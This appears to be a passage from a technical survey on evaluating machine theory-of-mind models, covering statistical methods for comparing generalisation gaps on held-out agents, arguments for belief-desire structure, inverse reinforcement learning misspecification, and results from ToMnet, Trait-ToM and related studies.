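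*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for tests of language models, where several questions often share a passage of text. The formula adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group. This term is large if the model tends to get both questions right or both wrong. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, but by only 10% on another reading test, so its size is hard to guess in advance. For mental-state models, the test items are grouped by agent instead of by passage.

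A researcher can also get an interval by drawing 15 agents at random from the 15 in the set, allowing repeats and keeping all the episodes of each agent drawn, then recalculating the score and repeating this a few thousand times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions in the same way, keeping all the paraphrases of each question drawn. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

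The correction can change a study's conclusions. Doering and colleagues tested whether their model lowers the probability of a destination when they edit its belief input to mark the place as closed. On seen agents, the p-value was 0.0001 when they counted episodes and 0.052 when they used one average per agent. The shaded bands on their accuracy graphs show the variation between three training runs. Those bands would be no wider with five agents instead of 15, so they can't show whether a gap would reappear with other agents.

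If agents contribute different numbers of episodes, the researcher also has to choose whether to average over episodes or over agents. Suppose a model is right on 50% of 90 episodes from one person and 10% of 10 episodes from another. Its accuracy is 46% averaged over episodes and 30% averaged over the two people. The average over people is the better estimate of how the model will do on a new person, although with only two people it would be very uncertain.

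### Comparing two models' gaps

Testing whether structured models generalise better than unstructured ones means testing the difference between their gaps. A common mistake is to test each gap separately and conclude that the models differ because only one gap is statistically significant. With a margin of error of 12 points, a gap of 13 points is significant and a gap of 11 is not, even though they differ by only 2 points.

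The two models should make predictions for the same episodes of the same agents. For each agent, the researcher subtracts model B's accuracy from model A's and calls the result D. Then:

A's gap − B's gap = average D over seen agents − average D over held-out agents

The standard error comes from how much D varies between agents. If the same agents are hard for both models, that shared difficulty cancels out of D. In the example with 15 agents per set, treating the two models' gaps as independent would give a margin of about 17 points for their difference. If the models' accuracies on individual agents have a correlation of 0.8, the paired calculation reduces that margin to about 8 points. Miller recommends paired differences for the same reason and gives a version for clustered data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, is built around paired and clustered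 data. Resampling agents also works, as long as it keeps both models' scores for each agent together.

Random variation in a model's own answers adds further noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired comparison on a 164-question programming test has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2. A mental-state model that outputs probabilities doesn't have this problem if the researcher scores the probabilities directly. In a simulation, the researcher can also remove some of the agent's randomness by scoring the forecast against the agent's true probabilities instead of the one goal it chose.

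Doering and colleagues compare their models with McNemar's test, which uses the episodes that exactly one of the two models gets right. Pairing episodes this way doesn't by itself solve the clustering problem, because the test still treats 32 episodes from one pedestrian as independent. Doering and colleagues therefore advise caution with borderline p-values.

Both models are tested on the same agents, so the difference between the two ceilings affects both gaps equally and cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. A researcher can therefore tell which model's distance from the ceiling grows more on new agents without knowing where the ceiling is.

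A model with a smaller gap isn't necessarily better. If model A scores 60% on seen agents and 50% on held-out ones, and model B scores 40% on both, B has no gap but is less accurate on both groups. A model that ignores its input and gives every goal the same probability never has a gap in log loss. When choosing a model to use on new agents, the score on held-out agents matters most. The gap is more useful for finding out why that score is low.

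### What a report should state

A reader needs the scores on both seen and held-out agents, because a good model and a useless one can have the same gap. The ceiling for each set of agents shows how much of the gap is due to the agents. The number of agents and the amount of context should be reported with the scores, and the intervals should be calculated from variation between agents. Miller similarly recommends that researchers evaluating language models report the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

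An imaginary study with 32 episodes per agent and a within-agent correlation of 0.1 might report:

| | Seen agents | Held-out agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 | 15 |
| Test episodes | 480 | 480 |
| Past episodes given as context | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy (95% interval, by agent) | 62% (53 to 71) | 58% (49 to 67) |
| Ceiling with the same context | 70% | 78% |
| Shortfall from the ceiling | 8 points | 20 points |

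The accuracy gap is 4 points, with an interval from −9 to 17. Accuracy is 12 points further below the ceiling on held-out agents than on seen agents. The accuracy gap is smaller because the held-out agents are easier to predict, so that gap alone would suggest that the model transfers well to new agents. The 12-point difference needs its own interval, which the researcher can calculate from each agent's shortfall. The same table for log loss would show whether the model is also too confident about the new agents.

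## Why explicit desires and beliefs might help with new agents, and when they might not

The argument that structured models should cope better with new agents has four premises:

1. Agents differ in their preferences and beliefs, but they all turn these into actions by the same rule.
2. A model that keeps this rule separate can reuse it for a new agent, and only has to estimate the agent's preferences and beliefs.
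3. The rule in the model is the one that the agents follow.
4. A few observations of the new agent are enough to estimate both its preferences and its beliefs.

If all four are true, a structured model should get about as close to the ceiling on held-out agents as on seen ones.

Economists similarly argue that inferring people's preferences can help predict their behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast models that do this with "reduced-form" models, which only summarise behaviour. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been so high for so long that past behaviour gives little evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated the market under other rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a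 higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The prediction depends on people keeping the same preferences and decision rule when the tax changes.

For cafés, the shared rule might be that people choose among the cafés they believe to be open, in proportion to how much they like each one:

P(goes to café i) = preference for i / sum of the preferences for all cafés believed open

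Doering and colleagues use a rule like this in their campus simulation. Each pedestrian picks an activity, chooses a place for it that they believe is open, and walks there by a nearly direct route. The held-out pedestrians follow the same rule, so the first premise is true by construction. The simulation has 24 places, which allows about 17 million combinations of places believed open and closed, and the training data contain eight of them. The rule covers every combination, whereas a model without it has to generalise from those eight.

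### A preference that looks like its opposite

Carla eats lunch at one of two cafés near her office, A and B. When she thinks both are open, she goes to A on 70% of days and to B on the rest. She has heard a false rumour that A has closed, so she now goes to B every day. Two models receive ten of these lunches as context. Both start by treating every strength of preference for A, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely.

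One model is a visit counter with no variable for beliefs. After Carla has visited B ten times, it gives A a probability of 1/12. This works well until she hears that A is open. She then goes to A on 70% of days, but the counter still predicts B, so it is right on only 30%.

The other model uses the rule above and has a variable for whether Carla thinks A is closed, with a prior probability of 0.1. If she thinks so, ten visits to B are certain. If she doesn't, their probability is 1/11, averaged over the possible preferences. Bayes' rule gives:

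P(thinks A is closed | ten visits to B) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/11) = 0.55

If Carla thought A was closed, her visits are no evidence of how much she likes it, so the estimate stays at 0.5. If she thought it was open, the estimate is 1/12, as for the visit counter. Once she hears that A is open, the belief model gives A a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.08, or 0.31. It still predicts B, but its expected log loss is 0.93, compared with 1.77 for the visit counter and 0.61 for a predictor given her preferences. Adding a belief variable lets the model allow for a false belief, but ten identical lunches are not enough evidence to establish that Carla had one.

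Now suppose both models also receive ten lunches from before the rumour, seven of them at A. The visit counter pools all twenty lunches. The belief model treats the two periods separately, and calculates that ten consecutive visits to B would have a probability of only 0.0008 if Carla still thought A was open. It assigns a 99% probability to her thinking A is closed.

| Lunches in the context | Visit counter: probability of A after the news | Belief model: probability of A after the news |
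|---|---|---|
| 10 at B | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 7 at A and 3 at B, then 10 at B | 0.36 | 0.66 |

With the earlier lunches, the belief model comes close to the true 0.70. Doering and colleagues designed their model to make the same comparison, by inferring beliefs from both an agent's usual behaviour and its recent behaviour.

A test on more lunches from the rumour period would not reveal the visit counter's mistake. Given only the ten lunches at B, the visit counter assigns the next visit to B a probability of 0.92, and the belief model assigns 0.96. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

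### Could a network learn the rule unaided?

The visit counter is a very simple model, and a neural network trained on many people might do much better. Suppose the training data include people who stopped going to their favourite café and returned after an announcement that it was open. If the network receives the announcements as input, it can learn this pattern without a variable labelled "belief". Rawat and Rust similarly concede that reduced-form models can predict the effects of some policy changes if past policies varied enough. On this view, structure mainly substitutes for varied training data, and its advantage should shrink as the training data cover more agents and belief patterns.

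Supporters of structure can reply that no dataset will cover 17 million belief patterns, but a network may not need examples of them all. If it learns what people do when A is closed and when B is closed, it might predict what they do when both are closed, though this has to be tested.

A model can also keep the preferences separate and learn only the rule. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that had human-like faults, such as overconfidence or planning only a few steps ahead. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to infer what each agent wanted. This could give better results than assuming the wrong rule. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit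 of learning the faults. The experiments used a network design from 2016, so these errors might be smaller with a current one.

### When the rule is wrong

Suppose that Carla stopped going to A because she fell out with the owner, and that there was no rumour. The belief model assumes that preferences don't change, so it can explain the change only by a false belief, to which it assigns the same 99% as before. If Carla then mentions that A is open, the model gives a probability of 0.66 that she will go there, although she never will. The visit counter's 0.36 is also too high, but less so. Further lunches at B would reduce the visit counter's error, but would only increase the probability that the belief model assigns to a belief Carla doesn't have.

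*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning, which is closely related to inverse planning, infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour and an assumed decision rule. The reward function is a list of numbers that represents what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every situation, so more data could not help. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

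One part of the rule is the discount factor, which sets how much less the agent values a reward that comes one step later. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. The same is true if the model is slightly wrong about how actions change the environment.

This is because some very different rewards produce identical behaviour under one discount factor but not under another. Suppose an agent receives 900 points for stepping into a doorway and loses 1,000 for stepping out on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and the doorway doesn't affect the agent's choices. With a factor of 0.91, the later loss counts as 910, leaving a net loss of 10, which could outweigh everything else the agent wants.

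These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. For example, a model that allows only preferences among a few cafés cannot assign rewards to doorways. The results also concern errors in the inferred preferences, which don't always cause errors in prediction. Wrong preferences can still reproduce the observed behaviour when combined with the wrong rule used to infer them, and the mistake may appear only when the environment or the agent's beliefs change.

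Skalse and Abate also report that a wrong value of β, which sets how strictly an agent plans, is harmless for ranking behaviours when the observer knows the agent's full behaviour. The model in the lawn example had to estimate a probability from three steps, and its answer did depend on β.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce such errors. One is to learn the rule, as Shah and colleagues tried to do, and the other is to add detail to it by hand, as Evans and colleagues did for temptation. Evans and colleagues modelled an agent that ate at a doughnut shop in two episodes and at a vegetarian café in a third. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the vegetarian café overall and had given in to temptation when near the doughnuts. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat part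 of the behaviour as noise, which made its predictions less definite.

Adding the wrong detail can also do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a model that attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

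If the model assumes the right bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

### Telling preferences, beliefs and mistakes apart

An observer who knows everything an agent does may still be unable to tell why the agent does it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Carla may eat lunch at B because she likes B and chooses well, because she hates B and always picks the worst option,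 or because she has no preferences and follows a fixed routine.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than artificial ones such as the fixed routine, because it has to describe many human biases in detail. This argument may rule out too much, since similar reasoning would count against using simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions. The problem of reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

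The result is a smaller problem for predicting actions than for learning what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the agent's actions perfectly, and ask only how to divide the behaviour into rewards and planning. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity caused problems when researchers transferred an inferred reward to a new environment. The explanations of Carla's behaviour give the same prediction for tomorrow's lunch, but different predictions for what she will do after hearing that A is open.

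Later work has shown which extra assumptions help. Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed pairs, so they also assume either that the agent plans fairly well or that the observer knows what it wants in some of the tasks. Most structured mental-state models already assume fairly good planning. This assumption excludes a Carla who hates B, but it doesn't settle whether she dislikes A or thinks it is closed.

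Rawat and Rust report that if we know an agent's decision rule, we can identify its rewards up to a constant from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, and that if we know its rewards, we can identify its beliefs. The lunches from before the rumour help in the same way, because they show Carla's preferences when her beliefs were different.

Evans and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a scene where an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café while a noodle shop is closed. The agent may be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. If the agent knew, the route is no evidence of how much it likes noodles. People who saw such scenes also gave a range of explanations, so a good model should sometimes leave more than one explanation open.

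Beliefs about how the world works are harder still to recover. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows the system's objective, and the system correctly predicts the results of both treatments for its current patients. They construct two internal models that fit these facts equally well but predict different results for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds constant. One model gives the treatments success rates of 80% and 20%, and the other gives 40% and 80%, so the system would choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other. If the observer knows only that something about the environment will change, they can't rule out any action. Observing the system in several environments, or knowing more about what causes what, narrows the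 possibilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that see only part of their environment, because different hidden processes can lead to the same behaviour. These limits apply to both networks and structured models, since neither can extract information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Doering and colleagues, whose model learns from belief and desire labels, don't claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify beliefs or preferences.

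### What each side predicts for the gap

The arguments lead to different expectations about how much worse each kind of model will do on held-out agents than on seen ones. The expectations in the table are for seen and held-out agents that are equally predictable.

| If this is true | Structured model's gap | Unstructured model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold and training data are limited | Close to zero | Larger, especially for new belief patterns |
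| A network can learn the rule from enough varied agents | Close to zero | Shrinks towards zero as training agents and belief patterns are added |
| The structured model's rule is wrong in the same way for all agents | Possibly small, but with low accuracy on both groups | Depends on the training data |
| New agents follow a different rule from the training agents | Large | Large, unless training included similar rules |
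| The context can't separate preferences from beliefs | Small while beliefs stay the same, possibly large when they change | Small while beliefs stay the same, possibly large when they change |

A single comparison of gaps can't distinguish between all of these. If a structured model has the smaller gap after training on 15 agents, the result fits the views of both its supporters and the sceptics who expect networks to catch up. With 1,500 agents and many more belief patterns, supporters would expect the structured model to keep its advantage on patterns still absent from training, while sceptics would expect the advantage to disappear. If the structured model's rule is wrong, the network could overtake it on held-out agents, because more data can improve the network's predictions but can't correct a fixed rule.

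## ToMnet and its successors: new agents from familiar populations

Researchers who doubt that a model needs built-in structure, such as variables for beliefs or desires, expect a neural network to learn the rule that agents share if it sees enough different agents. ToMnet, which has no such variables, was an early test of that idea. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on one set of agents and tested it on another. Many later networks that predict unfamiliar agents build on its design.

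The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay still. In most of the experiments, reaching an object ended the episode. ToMnet received the whole grid and every move as input, but no information about the agent's identity, rewards or field of view.

### Three networks in one

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. One of them, the character network, reads the agent's past episodes, turns each one into a short list of numbers, and adds up the lists to produce the character embedding. Adding lets the network handle any number of past episodes, but it discards their order. If Ana used to prefer café A and now prefers C, the total would be the same as if she had switched from C to A.

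The mental-state network takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second embedding meant to capture what the agent believes and intends now. The prediction network combines the two embeddings with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, which objects it will reach by the end of the episode, and how much time it will spend in each square, with later visits counting for less.

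In the example of the student on the lawn, the character network would process the earlier walks and the mental-state network would process today's steps. The designers named the networks for what they hoped each would learn, but the training does not force preferences into one embedding and beliefs into the other.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three parts together to reduce the errors in all three forecasts. Most versions trained on two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in total, which is the figure in Jara-Ettinger's comparison with infants.

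### Agents from other populations

The agents in the first experiment chose among five actions with fixed probabilities and came from the Dirichlet populations used in the earlier calculation of the gap. For each population, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents. Each ToMnet's forecasts for new agents from the same population were close to those of exact Bayesian inference, which are the best possible. Its forecasts were worse for agents from other populations, for which it had the wrong prior.

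A ToMnet trained on a mixture of the most repetitive population and the most varied one learned to infer which population an agent probably came from, so it was not limited to either prior. An agent's first action doesn't help, because all five actions are equally common overall. If the second action repeats the first, exact inference gives a 79% probability that the agent belongs to the repetitive population; if it differs, the probability falls to 5%. A few observations are therefore enough to choose the right prior, if the training data included both populations.

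The second experiment gave the agents preferences. Each agent planned the best route to an object, weighing the reward for that object against a small penalty per step. For a fifth of the agents, the penalty was fifty times higher, so they usually went to whatever was nearest. An agent that goes to a nearby green object may prefer green or may have the higher penalty. After seeing one episode like this, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would again choose something close. After seeing an agent take a long route to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would choose orange from every starting point. The network could make this distinction without a variable for preferences or penalties, but its training data contained both kinds of agent.

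### New agents that differ only in their random seed

In the third experiment, the agents were neural networks that had learned by trial and error to collect rewards. They earned the most by stepping on a marked square, called the subgoal, before going to their favourite object. Some were blind but had a memory, some saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both. The three designs, four possible favourites and ten random seeds gave 120 agents for training. Another 120, from ten other seeds, were held out.

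ToMnet received four complete past episodes of each agent and the start of a new episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained versions that lacked the character network, the mental-state network, or both. In the table, a positive gap means a higher loss on held-out agents.

| Parts included | Action loss, seen agents | Action loss, held-out agents | Action gap | Object gap | Time-per-square gap |
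|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.14 | 1.12 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Character network | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mental-state network | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

Spreading the probability evenly over five actions would give a loss of 1.61. The full model's loss of 0.73 on held-out agents means that it typically gave a probability of about 0.48 to the action the agent took. The model also depended heavily on having the right agent's history. When the researchers shuffled the character embeddings between held-out agents, the action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than an even spread.

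Only the version without a character network had a sizeable gap in action loss. Rabinowitz and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it fits the earlier argument that the advantage on seen agents is largest without context. This version may be able to identify an agent from its opening moves in an episode and use what it learned about that agent's habits in training. The version with neither a character network nor a mental-state network receives only the current position, so it can't identify agents and has no advantage on seen ones. This explanation is tentative, because the version without a character network had no such gap in its other two forecasts.

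The full model's gap of 0.01 is not very impressive, because the held-out agents were similar to the training agents. The two sets shared designs, favourites, a task and a learning algorithm. The researchers had trained 33 networks of each kind, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and randomly split these competent agents into halves for training and testing. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes the general problem as learning a mapping from all possible pairs of agents and environments to models of them. A test with new random seeds covers very little of that range.

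The agents are also less varied than their number suggests. Each trained network had one favourite object, and the researchers made three more agents from it by swapping the object colours in its input, so the 120 held-out agents came from only 30 networks. The published losses have no uncertainty intervals, and with 30 independent networks in each set, gaps of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. The negative gaps, too, may mean only that the held-out agents happened to be slightly easier to predict.

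A new random seed can still change how an agent behaves. Among the agents with a window but no memory, some explored by keeping a wall on their right and others by keeping it on their left. The researchers discovered this only when a version of ToMnet with a more compressed character embedding sorted the held-out agents into two clusters. But both habits probably occurred among the training agents too. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not, for example, leave every agent that preferred blue out of training and then test on those agents.

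### False beliefs that were absent from training

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped the positions of the four objects 10% of the times an agent stepped on the subgoal. An agent with a 5-by-5 window saw the swap only if it happened within two squares. Otherwise, the agent kept acting as if its favourite object were still where it had last seen it. ToMnet always saw the swap, but it had to predict the agent's move from what the agent could know, as a child has to do in the Sally-Anne test.

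The researchers built scenes in which an agent saw its favourite object, walked away to the subgoal and then had to go back. If a swap happened within view, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location, but if it happened out of view, the agent turned back as usual. ToMnet, trained on 40 agents and tested on 40 held-out ones, predicted this pattern. In randomly generated mazes its predictions were less accurate, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on agents that couldn't have seen them. Another version, trained on agents with fields of view of several sizes, inferred from past episodes how far each agent could see.

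The researchers then removed all swaps from the training data, so that no training agent acted on a false belief about an object that had moved. ToMnet's predictions about swaps kept the same general shape. This experiment tests held-out agents with a held-out kind of belief, which is the hardest cell in the two-by-two design.

However, the test in the random mazes compared how much a swap changed ToMnet's forecast with how much it changed the agent's behaviour. It did not measure how accurate the forecasts were after a swap. A network that had learned only that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next step might produce a similar pattern. But ToMnet also correctly predicted that agents would change course later, once they had discovered the swap, which is harder to explain by distance alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not credit ToMnet's design, which they call very straightforward.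 They conclude that a network can learn this much about false beliefs just by watching competent agents that see only part of their surroundings.

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) are more sceptical. They built ToMnet-N, an open-source version without the network for past episodes, and trained it on more varied maps. It predicted agents accurately in a false-belief test, but about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios, and they attribute its success to pattern recognition. That objection does not apply to the ToMnet trained without swaps. The paper offers little evidence about the gap between seen and held-out agents, because it gives no accuracy figures and a model that ignores past episodes can't adapt to a new individual.

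In a final experiment, ToMnet was trained to predict agents' beliefs. The agents had an extra output that reported where they thought each object was, and these reports served as labels. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrow view held more false beliefs, but its action forecasts did not depend on its belief forecasts. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that the method would scale, because real agents rarely reveal their beliefs in such detail and labeling their beliefs about everything would be impossible.

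### Letting past behaviour set the weights

ToMnet feeds its character embedding into a prediction network whose weights are the same for every agent. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trait-ToM, in which a second network takes the agent's past episodes as input and generates the weights of two layers of the prediction network. The mapping from situation to prediction therefore differs between agents. ToMnet can in principle learn such agent-specific mappings too, but Nguyen and colleagues expected Trait-ToM to learn them more easily.

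Their agents each had to pick up a key of their favourite colour and take it to the door of that colour. The 32 types of agent combined four colours, four sizes of view and two ways of searching. Random searchers wandered until they saw the object they wanted. Hypothesis testers guessed where the object was, went to look, and guessed again if they were wrong. At each step an agent had one of three intentions: to find an object, go to it or pick it up. Both models trained on labels for the agent's favourite colour and current intention, and received three past episodes as context.

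Mixed training used all 32 types throughout. Sequential training used one combination of view and search method at a time, for 30,000 steps each, without returning to earlier combinations. The table gives the accuracy of the models' intention forecasts at the end of training, averaged over six runs.

| Training | Agents tested | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Random searchers | 88.1% | 91.0% |
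| Mixed | Hypothesis testers | 75.9% | 82.1% |
| Sequential, hypothesis testers first | Random searchers | 53.2% | 55.6% |
| Sequential, hypothesis testers first | Hypothesis testers | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| Sequential, random searchers first | Random searchers | 36.6% | 47.3% |
| Sequential, random searchers first | Hypothesis testers | 46.6% | 54.6% |

Trait-ToM did better in every row. Its lead was 8 to 11 points when the random searchers came first, but only 2 to 3 points when the hypothesis testers did, which is about as much as the runs varied. Its lead in predicting the next action was smaller, between 0.1 and 5.7 points, and came mostly from steps on which the agent turned. Nguyen and colleagues argue that anyone can predict a step forward from the current path, whereas a turn depends on how the agent searches and how far it sees.

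These figures don't measure generalisation to held-out agents. The agents followed written rules, so two agents of the same type differed only by chance, and the models had trained on all 32 types by the time of the test. The large losses from sequential training mainly reflect how well each model handles training on one type after another.

Nguyen and colleagues included one test on unfamiliar agent types. At each stage of sequential training, they measured how well the models predicted the intentions of types not yet introduced, and averaged the results. Trait-ToM scored higher than ToMnet in both sequences. These agents were less familiar than ToMnet's held-out ones, because the model had not yet seen their combination of view and search method. But they had the same favourite colours as earlier agents, and often the same search method. The average also combines small changes, such as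 a slightly wider view, with the switch from one search method to the other, so it can't show which of these the models handled well.

The two models performed similarly on false beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues swapped objects after an agent had picked up its key, then compared the predicted change in the agent's future path with the real change. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.93 for ToMnet and between 0.86 and 0.94 for Trait-ToM, depending on how far the agent could see. The training data for this test could include swaps. The researchers also used both models to advise an agent that didn't know its door had moved. Advice based on Trait-ToM led to more successes with fewer interventions. Trait-ToM has no variable for beliefs, so its improvements show that an unstructured model can get better at using context without becoming more structured.

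### A robot that uses its own beliefs as labels

Belief labels are hard to obtain for other agents, but a robot that plans with explicit beliefs can record its own. Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, proposed training a network on the robot's own behaviour and beliefs and then using it to predict others. They tested the idea in simulation, on 11-by-11 grids with one target and three other objects. The robot knew where the walls were but saw the target only within a 5-by-5 window. It kept a probability for each place where the target might be and chose each move by simulating possible futures.

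Two networks received up to five recent steps and predicted which square held the target. They were identical except that one was also trained to predict the robot's beliefs. As with ToMnet's belief reports, the belief prediction did not have to feed into the target prediction. The comparison therefore tests whether training on belief labels helps, not whether it helps to base the target prediction on predicted beliefs. Neither network received past episodes, so neither could learn a particular agent's habits.

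The labels' effect depended on the amount of training data. With five training maps, the network with belief labels was 2.3 points less accurate than the network without them. With 25 maps it was 1.9 points more accurate, at 69.5%, and with 300 maps it was only 0.8 points more accurate. The labels helped more when the target was out of the agent's sight and all three other objects were in view, raising accuracy from 51% to 58% with 15 maps, but with 300 maps the network without labels was 1.5 points more accurate in these cases. Bianco and Ognibene suggest that the extra task stops the network from fitting accidental patterns in a small dataset, and that a large dataset makes the task unnecessary.

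In some situations the labels still helped when there was more training data. After training on 120 maps, the labels raised accuracy from 44% to 57% when another object lay in line with the agent's path to a visible target. An agent walking toward an object may be going to it or past it, and knowing what the agent has already seen helps to tell which.

Bianco and Ognibene then tested both networks on agents that simulated fewer futures before each move than the robot did, as few as 25 instead of 250. These agents took up to four times as long to find the target.

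| Training | Agents like the robot | Weakest planners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 maps, with belief labels | 69.45% | 65.83% | 3.62 points |
| 25 maps, without | 67.57% | 65.00% | 2.57 points |
| 120 maps, with belief labels | 71.47% | 68.50% | 2.97 points |
| 120 maps, without | 70.46% | 68.61% | 1.85 points |

Both networks still predicted the weakest planners fairly well. Bianco and Ognibene conclude that the benefit of learning beliefs carries over to different agents, but their results only partly support this. The lead of the network with belief labels fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 with 25 maps, and disappeared with 120. In both cases, that network had the larger gap between seen and held-out agents, by about one point. Both networks were tested on the same agents, so the difficulty of predicting weak planners can't explain this difference.

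One possible reason is that the labels taught the network how beliefs lead to action in one planner, which would be less useful for predicting an agent that makes poorer use of its beliefs. The evidence is weak, though. Each network's accuracy is an average over 18 training runs, and if the averages are independent, the one-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about half a point. That error covers only variation between training runs. The test used a few settings of one planner, so it can't show how the networks would do with other kinds of agents.

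### Later uses of the design

Researchers have since adapted ToMnet to other kinds of behaviour. Mao and colleagues describe ToMnet+, which infers who is close to whom from past interactions to predict whom an agent will turn to for support. Another variant, ToMnet-G, was evaluated on a test modelled on infant psychology.

Swaby, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence*, applied the design to simulated attacks on computer networks. ToMnet needs a grid of fixed size, so they replaced its components with graph neural networks, which can process any arrangement of linked machines. Given eight past attacks, the model predicts which of three valuable machines an attacker will target and the route it will take. They score the predicted route by how far its probability would have to move through the network to match the real route, as a fraction of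 the greatest distance between any two machines. A near miss therefore scores better than a forecast in the wrong part of the network.

Swaby and colleagues report accurate predictions for unseen attackers on networks of 30 to 90 machines. But all 1,000 attackers drew their preferences from one Dirichlet distribution, so the unseen attackers were again new individuals from a familiar population. The distribution used α = 0.01, the value that gave the most repetitive population in ToMnet's first experiment. If preferences alone decided the target, an attacker would repeat its previous choice about 98% of the time. Distance also affected the choice, but a model that simply predicted each attacker's usual target would probably do well too.

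Other researchers have given the outputs more definite meanings. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a network of this type to help an AI player cooperate with partners it did not train with in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare food together. The network learns from labels to predict intentions from a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. Doering and colleagues go further by designing their campus model to keep beliefs and desires apart. They credit both ToMnet and Trait-ToM with generalising across agents, but object that the embeddings may mix the two.

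## Two tests modelled on infant psychology: AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet's held-out agents moved through the same kinds of maze as its training agents. Two tests from 2021 put new agents into new kinds of situation, and both take their format from research on babies. Infants can't say what they expect, but they tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so psychologists show them a scene several times, change it, and time how long they look. In a 1998 study by Woodward, babies of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked longer if the hand reached left for the bear. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

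A model takes the test in much the same way. It receives one or more familiarisation videos of an agent, then a test video with an expected and a surprising version. The model gives each version a surprise rating, usually based on how far the agent's behaviour departs from the model's prediction. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the surprising version gets the higher rating, so guessing scores 50%. The training videos show only expected behaviour.

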